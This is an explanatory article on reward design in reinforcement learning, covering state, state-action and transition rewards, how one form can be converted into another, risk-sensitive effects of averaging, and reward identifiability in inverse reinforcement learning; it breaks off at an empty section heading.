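# Reward design in reinforcement learning: what a reward can depend on, and when rewarding only the goal is enough

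## What is a reward function, and what can it depend on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that sets this number. Designers use the reward function to state the task. A robot that receives a point for each empty can it collects should learn to collect cans, and a chess program that receives 1 for a win and -1 for a loss should learn to win. Engineers have trained game players, walking robots and language models this way.

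The designer of a reward function must decide what the reward can depend on. It can depend on the agent's situation alone, on the situation and the action, or on the situation, the action and the action's outcome. The designer must also decide whether to reward each bit of progress or only reaching the goal.

Reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. They also count whatever computes the reward as part of the environment, even when it is inside the robot's own body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

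### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics P(s' | s, a), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics are the probabilities that action a in state s leads to state s'. At each time step, the agent observes the state s and takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s', and the agent receives a reward.

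"Markov" means that once we know the current state and action, nothing earlier affects what comes next. Sutton and Barto describe this as a requirement on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a robot's battery level affects what it can do, the battery level belongs in the state. In *A Notation for Markov Decision Processes*, Thomas and Okal (2015) assume that the reward, too, may depend on the state before the step, the action and the state after it, but on nothing earlier. The reward may still be random when all three are fixed, in which case R(s, a, s') stands for its average.

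A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. The return is what the agent tries to maximise, namely the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, so after ten steps it counts for about 0.35. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 - γ), which is 10 here. In *Objectives*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) also interprets γ as the agent's constant chance of surviving each step. The agent then lasts 1/(1 - γ) steps on average, and its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. When every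 episode is sure to end, γ can be 1, and the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

Both the policy and the dynamics can involve chance, so agents compare expected returns. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the expected return from s under policy π. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

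### Three forms of reward

A *state reward*, R(s), depends only on the agent's current state. For a shop that wants short queues, Van Roy subtracts one point per waiting customer at each moment, so the reward is minus the length of the queue, whatever the staff are doing.

A *state-action reward*, R(s, a), depends on the choice as well. Van Roy's example is a concert promoter who sells standard and VIP tickets and must decide, moment by moment, whether to accept a request for a standard one. Say a standard request at $50 arrives with probability 0.4 and a VIP request at $120 with probability 0.1. Accepting standard requests then brings in $32 on average over the next moment, and refusing them $12. (Refusing may still be wise, if the hall is small and VIPs are on their way.)

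A *transition reward*, R(s, a, s'), also depends on the next state, s'. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that collects drink cans and whose battery is either high or low. If it searches for cans on a low battery, the battery may last, and the robot earns a point for each can it finds. Or the battery may run out, in which case somebody has to rescue and recharge the robot, and it loses 3 points. The starting state and the action are the same in both cases, so the reward has to depend on the next state to distinguish them.

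A grid world, a standard example in which a robot moves between squares, shows even more clearly why the third form is needed. In Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the grid is ten squares by ten, and the robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. If the move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is and loses a point.

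Put the robot on the right-hand edge, away from the corners, and let it try to go up. It usually does. One time in ten it lurches to the right instead, hits the wall and pays. The state and the action therefore fix only the chance of a penalty, not the penalty itself. The final square does no better, since a robot that tried to go up and now stands on an edge square may have arrived from the square below, at no cost, or may have been there all along and hit the wall. Compare the two squares, however, and the matter is settled:

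R(s, a, s') = -1 if s' = s, and 0 otherwise

(This ignores four special squares that have their own prizes and penalties.) The reward doesn't need to depend on the action, because the two squares already determine it. The difficulty comes from randomness. In a similar grid from Sutton and Barto, every move succeeds, so a robot that tries to go right from the right-hand edge is certain to hit the wall, and a state-action reward is enough.

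### The Bellman equation

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this dependence, and most learning algorithms rest on it. For a fixed policy and a transition reward it reads

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. The bracket holds the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the place where that step ends. The inner sum averages the bracket over possible outcomes, which gives the Q-value of the action, and the outer sum averages over the agent's own choices. For the best policy a maximum replaces the outer average:

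V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

If the reward does not depend on s', it is the same for every outcome, and because the probabilities sum to 1 it can move outside the sum:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) V(s')]

A reward that does not depend on the action either can move outside the maximum as well:

V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) V(s')

In this last version, the agent gets the current reward just by being in s, so its choice of action depends only on where it goes next. The equation uses a transition reward only through its average over next states, and conversions between the forms rely on this. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, write this average as Σ R(s, a, s') P(s' | s, a) and use the letter r for both the average and the full transition reward.

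### Reward on leaving or reward on entering

The short form R(s) is ambiguous because each step involves two states, the one the agent leaves and the one it enters, and the reward could depend on either. The version of the Bellman equation just given uses the state the agent leaves. Many programs instead use the state it enters, which amounts to a transition reward that depends only on s'.

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a small grid, four squares by three, that has appeared in both versions. One terminal square is worth 1 and another -1, and everything else costs 0.04. Svoboda (2022), in *Sequential decisions under uncertainty*, teaches it with a state reward of -0.04 for each ordinary square. Hahsler, in *MDP*, programs it with the reward on the move, so that the step into a terminal square earns 1 or -1 in place of the usual charge. Hahsler's best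 policy, without discounting, is worth 0.745 from the starting square. Pay on leaving instead, and the same policy is worth 0.705, because the agent also pays 0.04 for the square where it starts. In general

V_leaving(s) = R(s) + γ V_entering(s)

Nothing the agent does can alter the first term, so the best policy is the same under both conventions.

If the agent receives the goal's reward only on leaving the goal, a program that ends the episode on arrival never gives that reward, and every run scores the same as if the goal did not exist. Svoboda's lecture notes avoid this by giving a terminal square a single action, "exit", which triggers the reward. Poole and Mackworth state that, on their grid, the robot receives the reward for a reward square when it acts there, not when it arrives. Their wall penalty depends on both where the move starts and where it ends, so the same example uses two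 reward timings.

Texts also differ in how they number rewards. Thomas and Okal write R_t for the reward that follows the action at time t, while Sutton and Barto write R_{t+1} because the reward and the next state arrive together. Sutton and Barto add in a footnote that, unfortunately, both conventions are common. A reader who takes a formula from one text and code from another can easily be off by one time step, which introduces an erroneous factor of γ when rewards are discounted.

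Standard texts differ on the form of the reward function. Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), an early and influential treatment, starts with a reward for each transition and then averages it. Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook works mainly with R(s, a), while his newer book with Chan presents both R(s, a) and R(s, a, s') and says the choice depends on the application. Russell and Norvig long used R(s). *Exercise 17.6* from their book introduces R(s, a) and R(s, a, s') as variants that some people use, and the student must write the Bellman equation for each. Their fourth edition moved to R(s, a, s'). Sutton and Barto begin with the joint probability of the next state and the reward, and derive R(s, a) and R(s, a, s') from it. Poole and Mackworth use different forms within the same book. Their 2023 edition keeps the wall example in the section *Decision Processes*,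 with the remark that the reward depends on both states, but uses R(s, a) one chapter later in *Reinforcement Learning Problem*.

### A corridor, and two ways to pay for reaching its end

A simple task with a goal is a corridor whose squares are numbered from 0 to n. The agent starts at square 0, on the left, and the goal is square n, on the right. The agent has two actions, left and right. Each always moves it one square, except that going left from square 0 leaves it where it is. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal.

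The *goal reward* pays for arrival and for nothing else:

R(s, a, s') = 1 if s' = n, and 0 otherwise

The *step penalty* charges for time:

R(s, a, s') = -1 on every step until the episode ends at the goal

An agent that takes k steps to arrive has a return of γ^(k-1) under the goal reward. Under the step penalty its return is -k without discounting, or -(1 - γ^k)/(1 - γ) with it. For n = 5, an agent that always goes right has these values:

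| Square | Steps to goal | Value, goal reward, γ = 0.9 | Value, step penalty, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.656 | -5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.729 | -4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 | -3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | -2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| 5 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bellman equation links each row to the next. Under the goal reward, moving right from square 3 gives no immediate reward and leads to square 4, which has value 1, so the value of square 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The Q-values show how much a mistake reduces the return. From square 0, going right has a Q-value of 0.656, while going left has 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590, because the agent uses a step and stays in square 0. Under the step penalty, the same two actions have Q-values of -5 and -6.

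Both rewards are *sparse*, meaning that the reward is the same on every step, except perhaps on the rare ones that reach the goal. The step penalty is sparse even though it is never zero before the end, because the agent receives -1 whether it walks towards the goal or away from it. Until the agent has reached the goal at least once, it can't use the reward to work out which direction to go. A *dense* reward varies from step to step according to the agent's progress. In the corridor, a designer could give 1 for each step to the right and -1 for each step to the left. Sutton and Barto mention a larger example, robots that learn to walk with a reward at every moment in proportion to their forward speed.

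Sutton and Barto use the corridor's two sparse rewards for mazes. They present -1 per step as the common choice and 1 for escape in an exercise. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that the choice affects how hard it is to find the goal in the first place. Van Roy's lecture notes apply the goal reward to a language model that writes out the solution to a mathematical problem one token (a character or fragment of text) at a time. The state is the text so far, and each new token is an action. The reward is zero until the model ends its message, when it receives a positive reward if the solution passes a check.

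## Can a transition reward be rewritten as a simpler one?

A designer can always turn a transition reward into a simpler one in either of two ways. The first is to replace the rewards for an action's possible outcomes with their average, which adds no states and preserves every policy's expected return. The second is to add states that record what has just happened. This enlarges the model, sometimes greatly, but every run earns exactly what it did before.

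### Averaging over next states

Suppose an action leads to outcome A with probability 0.8 and to outcome B with probability 0.2, and the agent receives 10 for A and -5 for B. On average the action earns

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (-5) = 7

The averaged reward is 7 for taking the action, whichever outcome follows. In general

r(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) R(s, a, s')

Every policy has the same value under r as under R. To see why, fix a policy and a starting state. The reward has no influence on where a fixed policy takes the agent, so the same sequences of states and actions occur with the same probabilities in both cases. Now consider one time step, t. Among the runs in which the agent is in s at that step and takes a, a fraction P(s' | s, a) continue to s'. The mean of R(s, a, s') over those runs is therefore r(s, a). This is true for every s and a, so

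E[R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] = E[r(sₜ, aₜ)]

where E stands for the average over all runs. Multiplying both sides by the discount for step t and adding up the steps gives equal expected returns. (In a task that never ends, this requires γ below 1 and rewards that stay within fixed limits.) The argument also covers policies that act at random or remember the past, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

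If every policy keeps its value, the best policy remains the best. The Q-values don't change either. Say that A has value 20, that B has value 0, and that γ = 0.9. With the transition reward, the Q-value of the action is

0.8 × (10 + 0.9 × 20) + 0.2 × (-5 + 0) = 21.4

and with the averaged reward it is

7 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0) = 21.4

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that an agent needs only the expected reward for each state and action to make decisions, because it can affect its surroundings only through its actions. Once it has acted, whether A or B follows is random. The text adds that the three-argument form is common in model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns to predict the outcome of each transition.

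Many different transition rewards have the same average. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) uses the term S'-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves this average. For example, a reward of 0 for A and 35 for B also averages 7. An agent that maximizes its expected return will behave identically under both rewards, although the designer of the first evidently wanted A and the designer of the second wanted B. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value, because they don't affect the average.

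This matters to anyone inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the Q-function identifies the reward uniquely if the reward can depend only on s and a. If it can also depend on s', even exact Q-values for every state and action determine only the average reward for each state-action pair over the possible next states.

### An extra state for each transition

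The second half of *Exercise 17.6*, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, asks the student to convert R(s, a, s') to R(s, a), and then R(s, a) to R(s), so that the best policies stay the same. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, solves the first of these without taking any averages. For each transition from s to s' under action a, Busa inserts an extra state between the two, which can be written [s, a, s']. The new model works as follows:

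- Taking action a in s leads to [s, a, s'] with probability P(s' | s, a), and the reward is 0.
- The state [s, a, s'] has a single action, which always leads to s', and the reward is γ^(-1/2) R(s, a, s').
- The discount factor is γ^(1/2) instead of γ.

Each original step now takes two steps, each with a discount of γ^(1/2). The two discounts multiply to γ, so the state s' is discounted by the same amount as before. The reward arrives one new step late, and the factor γ^(-1/2) cancels the extra discount. If γ = 0.81, the new discount factor is 0.9. The extra state for outcome A has a reward of 10/0.9, or about 11.11, and the one for B has a reward of about -5.56. Discounting these once by 0.9 gives 10 and -5.

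The Bellman equation confirms that the values are unchanged. In the new model, an ordinary state has the value

V(s) = maxₐ [0 + γ^(1/2) Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) V([s, a, s'])]

and an extra state has the value

V([s, a, s']) = γ^(-1/2) R(s, a, s') + γ^(1/2) V(s')

Substitute the second line into the first. The factor γ^(1/2) cancels γ^(-1/2) in front of the reward, and it combines with the other γ^(1/2) in front of V(s') to give γ:

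V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

This is the Bellman equation of the original model. The agent has no choice in the extra states, so each policy in the original model corresponds to exactly one policy in the new model.

In a programming forum question, *How do I convert an MDP with the reward function*, Asher (2020) attributes the construction to Russell and Norvig's book of solutions and asks whether taking the expectation over s' would also work. By the proof above, it would for expected returns, and it is much simpler. But the extra states preserve the return of each run, not just the expected return. The reward for original step t, counting from 0, now arrives after 2t + 1 new steps, so its weight in the return is γ^((2t+1)/2) × γ^(-1/2) = γᵗ, as before.

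A programmer who uses the construction has to double any limit on episode length. The agent must also reach the last extra state before the episode ends, or it won't receive the final reward.

### Getting down to a state reward

Busa's construction does more than the exercise requires, because it converts R(s, a, s') to R(s) in a single conversion. The reward is 0 in every ordinary state, whatever the agent does, and each extra state has only one action, so the reward in the new model depends on the state alone.

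If the reward is already a state-action reward, fewer extra states will do. Busa leaves this case to the reader as "the same principle". The extra state has to record only the state and the action, so call it [s, a]. Taking a in s always leads to [s, a], with no reward. From there the agent's only action pays γ^(-1/2) R(s, a) and leads to s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The discount factor is again γ^(1/2), so

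V(s) = maxₐ γ^(1/2) V([s, a])

V([s, a]) = γ^(-1/2) R(s, a) + γ^(1/2) Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) V(s')

and together these give back V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) V(s')]. The only difference from the earlier version is that chance now acts after the extra state instead of before it.

With n states and m actions, this takes nm extra states, while adding one for each transition could take as many as n²m. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, those numbers are 400 and 40,000. But the grid has only about 1,600 possible transitions, because a robot that slips can still end up in only about four squares after each action. If any state can follow any other, though, the full n²m is needed.

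Some transition rewards turn into state rewards with no extra states. This works whenever the reward splits into a part for the state the agent leaves and a part for the state it enters:

R(s, a, s') = f(s) + γg(s')

The state reward f(s) + g(s), received on leaving s, can then replace the transition reward. The γ accounts for g(s') arriving one step later. As with any switch from reward on entering to reward on leaving, the return changes only by an amount fixed by the starting state, here g(s). Rewards that only mark some states as goals and others as failures split in this way. Pierre Lison gives them as the simple case in a comment on *What does the Reward function depend on in a Markov Decision Processes*, and adds that the right form depends on the domain. The corridor's goal reward is an example, with f = 0 everywhere and g = 1/γ at the goal, if the episode includes a last step out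 of the goal.

The penalty for hitting a wall does not split, and no state reward on the squares can replace it, even if every move succeeds. If x and y are neighbouring squares along the right-hand wall, a robot that steps back and forth between them never hits the wall, while a robot that keeps pushing right stays where it is and loses a point each time. Stepping back and forth is therefore better from either starting square.

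A state reward can't produce the same ranking. If R(x) is at least as high as R(y), consider a robot that starts in x. If it pushes against the wall, it stays in x and collects R(x) on every step. If it steps back and forth instead, it collects R(x) only half the time and R(y) the other half. The state reward therefore ranks pushing at least as high as stepping back and forth, when it should rank pushing lower. If R(y) is higher, the same argument applies to a robot that starts in y.

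The remedy is to add the missing fact to the state, and here that is cheaper than either general construction. The designer gives each edge square a second copy, for a robot that has just hit the wall there, and pays -1 for entering the copy. The robot can do the same things in both copies. A ten-by-ten grid has 36 edge squares, so it grows from 100 states to 136. For the wall penalty on this grid, the possibilities compare as follows:

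| Method | Resulting form | Extra states | Probabilities needed to set the rewards? | Same return in every run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over next states | R(s, a) | 0 | Yes | No |
| Average, then add a state for each state and action | R(s) | 400 | Yes | No |
| Add a state for each transition | R(s) | About 1,600 | No | Yes |
| Add a second copy of each edge square | R(s) | 36 | No | Yes |

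When the dynamics are deterministic, the question of the next state goes away. Each action in each state has a single outcome, s' = F(s, a), so

R(s, a, s') = R(s, a, F(s, a))

and the right-hand side depends only on s and a. There is nothing to average over and no spread to lose. In the corridor, "1 for arriving at square n" means the same as "1 for going right from square n - 1". A language model that writes a solution token by token is also in this position, because the next state is simply the old text with the new token at the end. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that in a deterministic MDP the action can stand in for the next state. The designer still has to know F to write the reward in the shorter form.

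### What the average leaves out

In the two-outcome example, replacing the possible rewards of 10 and -5 with their expected value, 7, removes the gamble. Puterman and Chan therefore offer the averaging formula only for decision makers who judge policies by expected rewards. A decision maker who cares about risk may want to know the probability of a heavy loss or of the total reaching some target, and averaging doesn't preserve these probabilities.

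*Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) demonstrates this with a small shop. (The paper's "state-based" rewards may also depend on the action.) The shop has room for two items and places orders in two successive periods. An order costs 4, plus 2 for each item, and every item sells for 8. In each period customers want no items, one or two, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Anything left at the end is worth 1. The shop starts empty. If it orders two items, which costs 8, its profit in the first period is -8, 0 or 8, depending on sales, and the average is 0.

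The two reward functions lead to the same best policy and the same expected total, but to different chances of reaching a target. With the real rewards, a shop can reach a total of at least 9 with probability 0.3125, while a calculation from the averaged rewards puts the best possible chance at 0.1875. For a target of 7.5, the probabilities are 0.6875 with the real rewards and 0.25 with the averaged ones.

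The averages can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose the shop has sold one of its first two items, so it has earned nothing so far and has one item left. To reach 9, it must order another item and sell both. It has a one-in-four chance of doing so, which would earn it 16 - 6 = 10. But the averaged reward for that order is only 2, so if the shop counts averaged rewards, the target seems out of reach and it has no reason to try for it.

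If a method for handling risk accepts only simple rewards, the designer can add states. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, do this slightly differently from Busa. They keep the original time steps, and each new state records the whole previous transition, including its reward. The agent receives that reward one step late, so they divide it by γ. Because the state includes the reward, the method works even when the reward is random for a given s, a and s'. They prove that the new model has the same distribution of returns as the old one, not just the same mean.

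They also tested how much this matters in a version of the shop that runs indefinitely, with a storage charge and γ = 0.95. They estimated the distribution of returns from each model and compared it with simulations. The estimated and simulated probabilities that the return is below a given amount differed by up to 0.145 with averaged rewards and up to 0.012 with the added states.

In that test the averaged rewards made the returns look less spread out than they were. Ma and Yu explain that averaging removes the variation between different outcomes of the same action. This is always true of the reward for a single step, but averaging can also make the return more spread out. Suppose that in the two-outcome example B leads to a further 15 points, after discounting, and A leads to nothing more. With the transition reward, the agent ends up with 10 in both cases. With the averaged reward it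 ends up with 7 after A or 22 after B, so an agent that dislikes risk might avoid the action even though its actual return doesn't vary.

Averaging also makes the reward depend on the dynamics. The 7 is correct only while A has probability 0.8, and has to be recalculated if that probability changes. The rewards of 10 and -5 describe what the designer wants, whatever the probabilities are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this independence from the dynamics as the main motivation for learning a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of copying the behaviour. A reward that doesn't depend on the dynamics is the most compact description of a task and the easiest to transfer.

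Skalse and colleagues call the choice of reward form "usually a formality" when a designer is modelling a task, because adding states always lets a simpler form express the same reward. They make an exception for learning a reward from data. The data may not record the extra states, so a researcher who assumes the form R(s, a) is assuming that the outcome of an action does not affect the reward.

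A designer who writes the reward by hand often can't calculate r(s, a), because nobody knows the transition probabilities. For example, the designer of an office robot can write R(s, a, s') by choosing a penalty of 3 points for a flat battery, but calculating r(s, a) also requires knowing how likely the battery is to run out.

The agent can learn the average itself. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience. After each action, the agent observes the reward and the next state, then moves its estimate a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of that state. Over many tries the estimate settles near the average. In the two-outcome example, ten tries might bring eight As and two Bs, which average 7. But the estimate is noisy. A single reward in this example has a standard deviation of 6, so the mean of a hundred tries will typically be off by about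 0.6. Ma and Yu note that ordinary Q-learning therefore averages the reward whether or not the designer has done so, and a risk-sensitive agent can't rely on it without the added states.

Even when the agent does the averaging, the designer may still need to know the dynamics. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, across several environments with the same states and actions, a task can have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them.

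## When does the choice of form change what the agent does?

The choice of form changes the agent's behaviour when someone uses a reward under different dynamics from those they wrote or learned it for. In the earlier example, an action leads to outcome A with probability 0.8 and to outcome B with probability 0.2. A reward of 10 for A and -5 for B averages 7, and so does a reward of 7 for either outcome. If both probabilities change to 0.5, the first reward averages 2.5, while the second still averages 7.

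Whether this affects behaviour depends on the agent's alternatives. Suppose the episode ends after one step, and a second action earns 5 for certain. At the old probabilities, the agent prefers the gamble under both rewards. At the new ones, it takes the safe 5 under (10, -5) but still gambles under (7, 7). If the designer meant (10, -5), the gambling agent earns on average 2.5 points less per episode than it would by taking the safe action.

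A designer who wrote down (10, -5) can avoid this by keeping the transition reward or recalculating the average. The problem is harder when nobody wrote the reward down. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. People often want to use that reward somewhere else, for example on a real robot after learning it in a simulator. But at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, an expert who maximises the expected return behaves identically under (10, -5) and (7, 7), so the program can't determine from the behaviour which reward is the right one.

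### How wrong a learned reward can be

Skalse and colleagues would call these two rewards S'-redistributions of each other, but only under the original dynamics, where their averages agree. Redistribution preserves the Q-values, so it also preserves any behaviour that depends on the reward only through them. This includes the behaviour described by the standard models of an expert, even those in which the expert makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often.

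As long as the dynamics stay the same, the ambiguity does no harm. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows how bad it can get when they change. Take any reward R₁, any two dynamics P₁ and P₂, and any target L(s, a), which can be a different number for each state and action. Then R₁ has an S'-redistribution R₂ under P₁ such that

Σₛ′ P₂(s' | s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = L(s, a)

for every s and a at which P₁ and P₂ differ. In other words, a reward can fit the training behaviour perfectly and have any expected value whatever in the new environment.

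The proof starts with a state and action at which the dynamics differ. The unknowns are R₂(s, a, s'), one for each next state, and they have to satisfy two linear equations, one for the average under P₁ and one for the average under P₂. Two such equations can conflict only if the coefficients of one are a multiple of the other's. The coefficients are probabilities, which sum to 1 in both equations, so the multiple would have to be 1 and the two sets of probabilities would be identical. They differ, so a solution exists. Each state-action pair has its own unknowns, so its equations can be solved separately.

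For the two-outcome action, let the learned reward be x for A and y for B, and aim for an average of -100 after the change:

0.8x + 0.2y = 7

0.5x + 0.5y = -100

The solution is x = 78.33 and y = -278.33. This reward explains the expert's behaviour in training as well as (10, -5) does. But after training, an agent that maximises it will give up almost anything to avoid an action whose true value is 2.5.

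If A has probability p, the average is 7 + (p - 0.8)(x - y). Training determines the 7 but not the gap x - y, so changing p from 0.8 to 0.79 can lower the average to -100 if the gap is 10,700. Giving the program bounds on the rewards could be a partial defence. If all rewards lie between -10 and 10, the gap is at most 20 and the same change in p moves the average by at most 0.2, which matters only when the agent's options are nearly tied.

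*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the result using a distance between reward functions. This distance has a maximum of 1 and bounds how much an agent can lose by maximising one reward when the other is correct. If the dynamics change in even one state, some rewards that explain the training behaviour are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment.

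They illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around, so that a robot leaving at the top comes back at the bottom. During training the floor is slippery. A robot that tries to go right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3, and the other directions work in the same way. Now compare two rewards that depend only on the direction of the actual move:

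| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | -1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | -1 | -2 |
| Left | -1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, -1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a dry floor, where the robot never moves diagonally, the two rewards are exact opposites. A program that learned the second reward when the first was correct would send the robot the wrong way there.

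Other kinds of data can remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues also consider people who compare short stretches of behaviour instead of demonstrating the task. Someone who compares an attempt that ended in A with one that ended in B gives direct evidence about the gap between 10 and -5. With unlimited comparisons, and a known rule for how often people misjudge them, a program can work out the reward for every transition possible in training. It can't work out the reward for other transitions, which is a problem if the simulator never lets the robot slip.

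### Learning a state reward only

A state-action reward can't depend on the next state s', so it leaves nothing to redistribute, but it can still depend on the dynamics in a different, hidden way. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') - Φ(s) to the reward, for some function Φ of the state, without changing the best policies. If the moves are deterministic, a program can write this addition as a state-action reward by filling in the state to which each action leads. If an action later leads to a different state, the addition is wrong because it still uses the old one.

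Suppose a program observes an expert who always goes right in the corridor from the first section, and learns to reward each action with its Q-value minus the value of the state. Going right then earns 0 everywhere, and going left earns a negative amount, such as 0.590 - 0.656 = -0.066 in square 0. This learned reward is the goal reward plus a shaping term, and it produces the correct behaviour under the original dynamics. Now suppose the controls are swapped, so that "left" moves the agent to the right and "right" moves it to the left. With the goal reward, an agent would learn to choose "left". With the learned reward, it keeps choosing "right" and never leaves square 0, because that reward still favours the action the expert chose, regardless of where it now leads.

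The usual remedy is to learn a reward that depends on the state alone. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with two models that they train against each other. One is the learner's policy, π. The other, the discriminator, receives a transition and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the learner:

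D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / [exp f(s, a, s') + π(a | s)]

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') - h(s)

The discriminator trains to tell the learner's transitions from the expert's, and the learner trains to make its transitions look like the expert's. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, so exp f equals the expert's probability of choosing the action. The function h is meant to absorb any shaping, leaving only the reward in g. To use the reward elsewhere, the researchers discard h and train a new agent from scratch on g.

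Fu and colleagues prove that a learned state reward is correct up to an added constant, and therefore works under all dynamics, if three conditions hold:

- The true reward is a state reward.
- The expert maximises the return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an expert sometimes takes every action, and the frequencies show how much better one action is than another.
- The training dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links count too.

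(The added constant is harmless if every run has the same length, but not if the agent can end an episode early.)

The corridor satisfies the third condition. From each square in the middle, the agent can move to either neighbour, which links squares two apart. From square 0, it can stay or move to square 1, which links the even squares to the odd ones.

The reason for the third condition is as follows. If two state rewards R and R' explain the same expert, then for some function f

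R'(s) - R(s) = γ Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) f(s') - f(s)

for every action a. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of f over next states must be the same for every action in s. When moves are deterministic, f therefore has the same value at every state that can follow s. The links carry this equality through the whole model, f is constant, and R' differs from R only by a constant.

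However, the argument has a gap when moves are random, because equal averages don't imply equal values. Suppose two actions have the same transition probabilities in every state, and every state can follow every other. All the states are linked, but the agent's choice of action makes no difference under a state reward, so its behaviour is the same whatever the reward. The argument needs the stricter condition that only a constant f may have the same average for every action in every state. Fu and colleagues' other result, that the method recovers g as the true reward plus a constant, already assumes deterministic dynamics.

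Restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state made a large difference in their experiments. In small random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, the true reward was 1 for acting in one state. The state-only version of the method recovered this reward. With a state-action reward, the same method learned a shaped version of it, and the resulting agent did only slightly better than chance after the dynamics changed. In a maze, the way around a wall was on the left in training and on the right in the test. Agents trained on the state-only reward were the only ones to reach the goal consistently, while those trained on the other learned rewards headed for the old, blocked route. They also taught a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Training on the learned state reward produced a new, crawling gait and a score of 130, compared with 316 for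 training on the true reward and -59 for copying the old policy.

However, a state reward can't express everything an expert may care about. It can express (10, -5) if A and B are different states. It can't penalize hitting a wall unless the state records the collision, or using energy when a gentle push and a hard push lead to the same place. If the expert pushes gently to save energy, a program restricted to state rewards has to attribute this to the places the expert visits, and that explanation may fail when the robot or the floor changes. Fu and colleagues' tests hint at this limitation even without a change of dynamics. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the version with a state-action reward scored 1,840.

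Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider the state-only assumption too strict, and try to learn a state-action reward that doesn't depend on the dynamics. They compress the state and the action separately, and train the compression so that another network can't predict the next state from the result. The discriminator receives only the compressed version, which contains little information that could form a shaping term. They also average over discriminators from different stages of training, because late ones no longer score a beginner's behavior well. On four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, agents trained on these rewards earned higher returns than agents trained with earlier adversarial methods. The approach has no guarantee like Fu and colleagues', though, and compression that removes information about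 where a robot ends up may also remove information about the penalty for pushing, since both depend on how hard the robot pushes.

### Watching the expert in more than one environment

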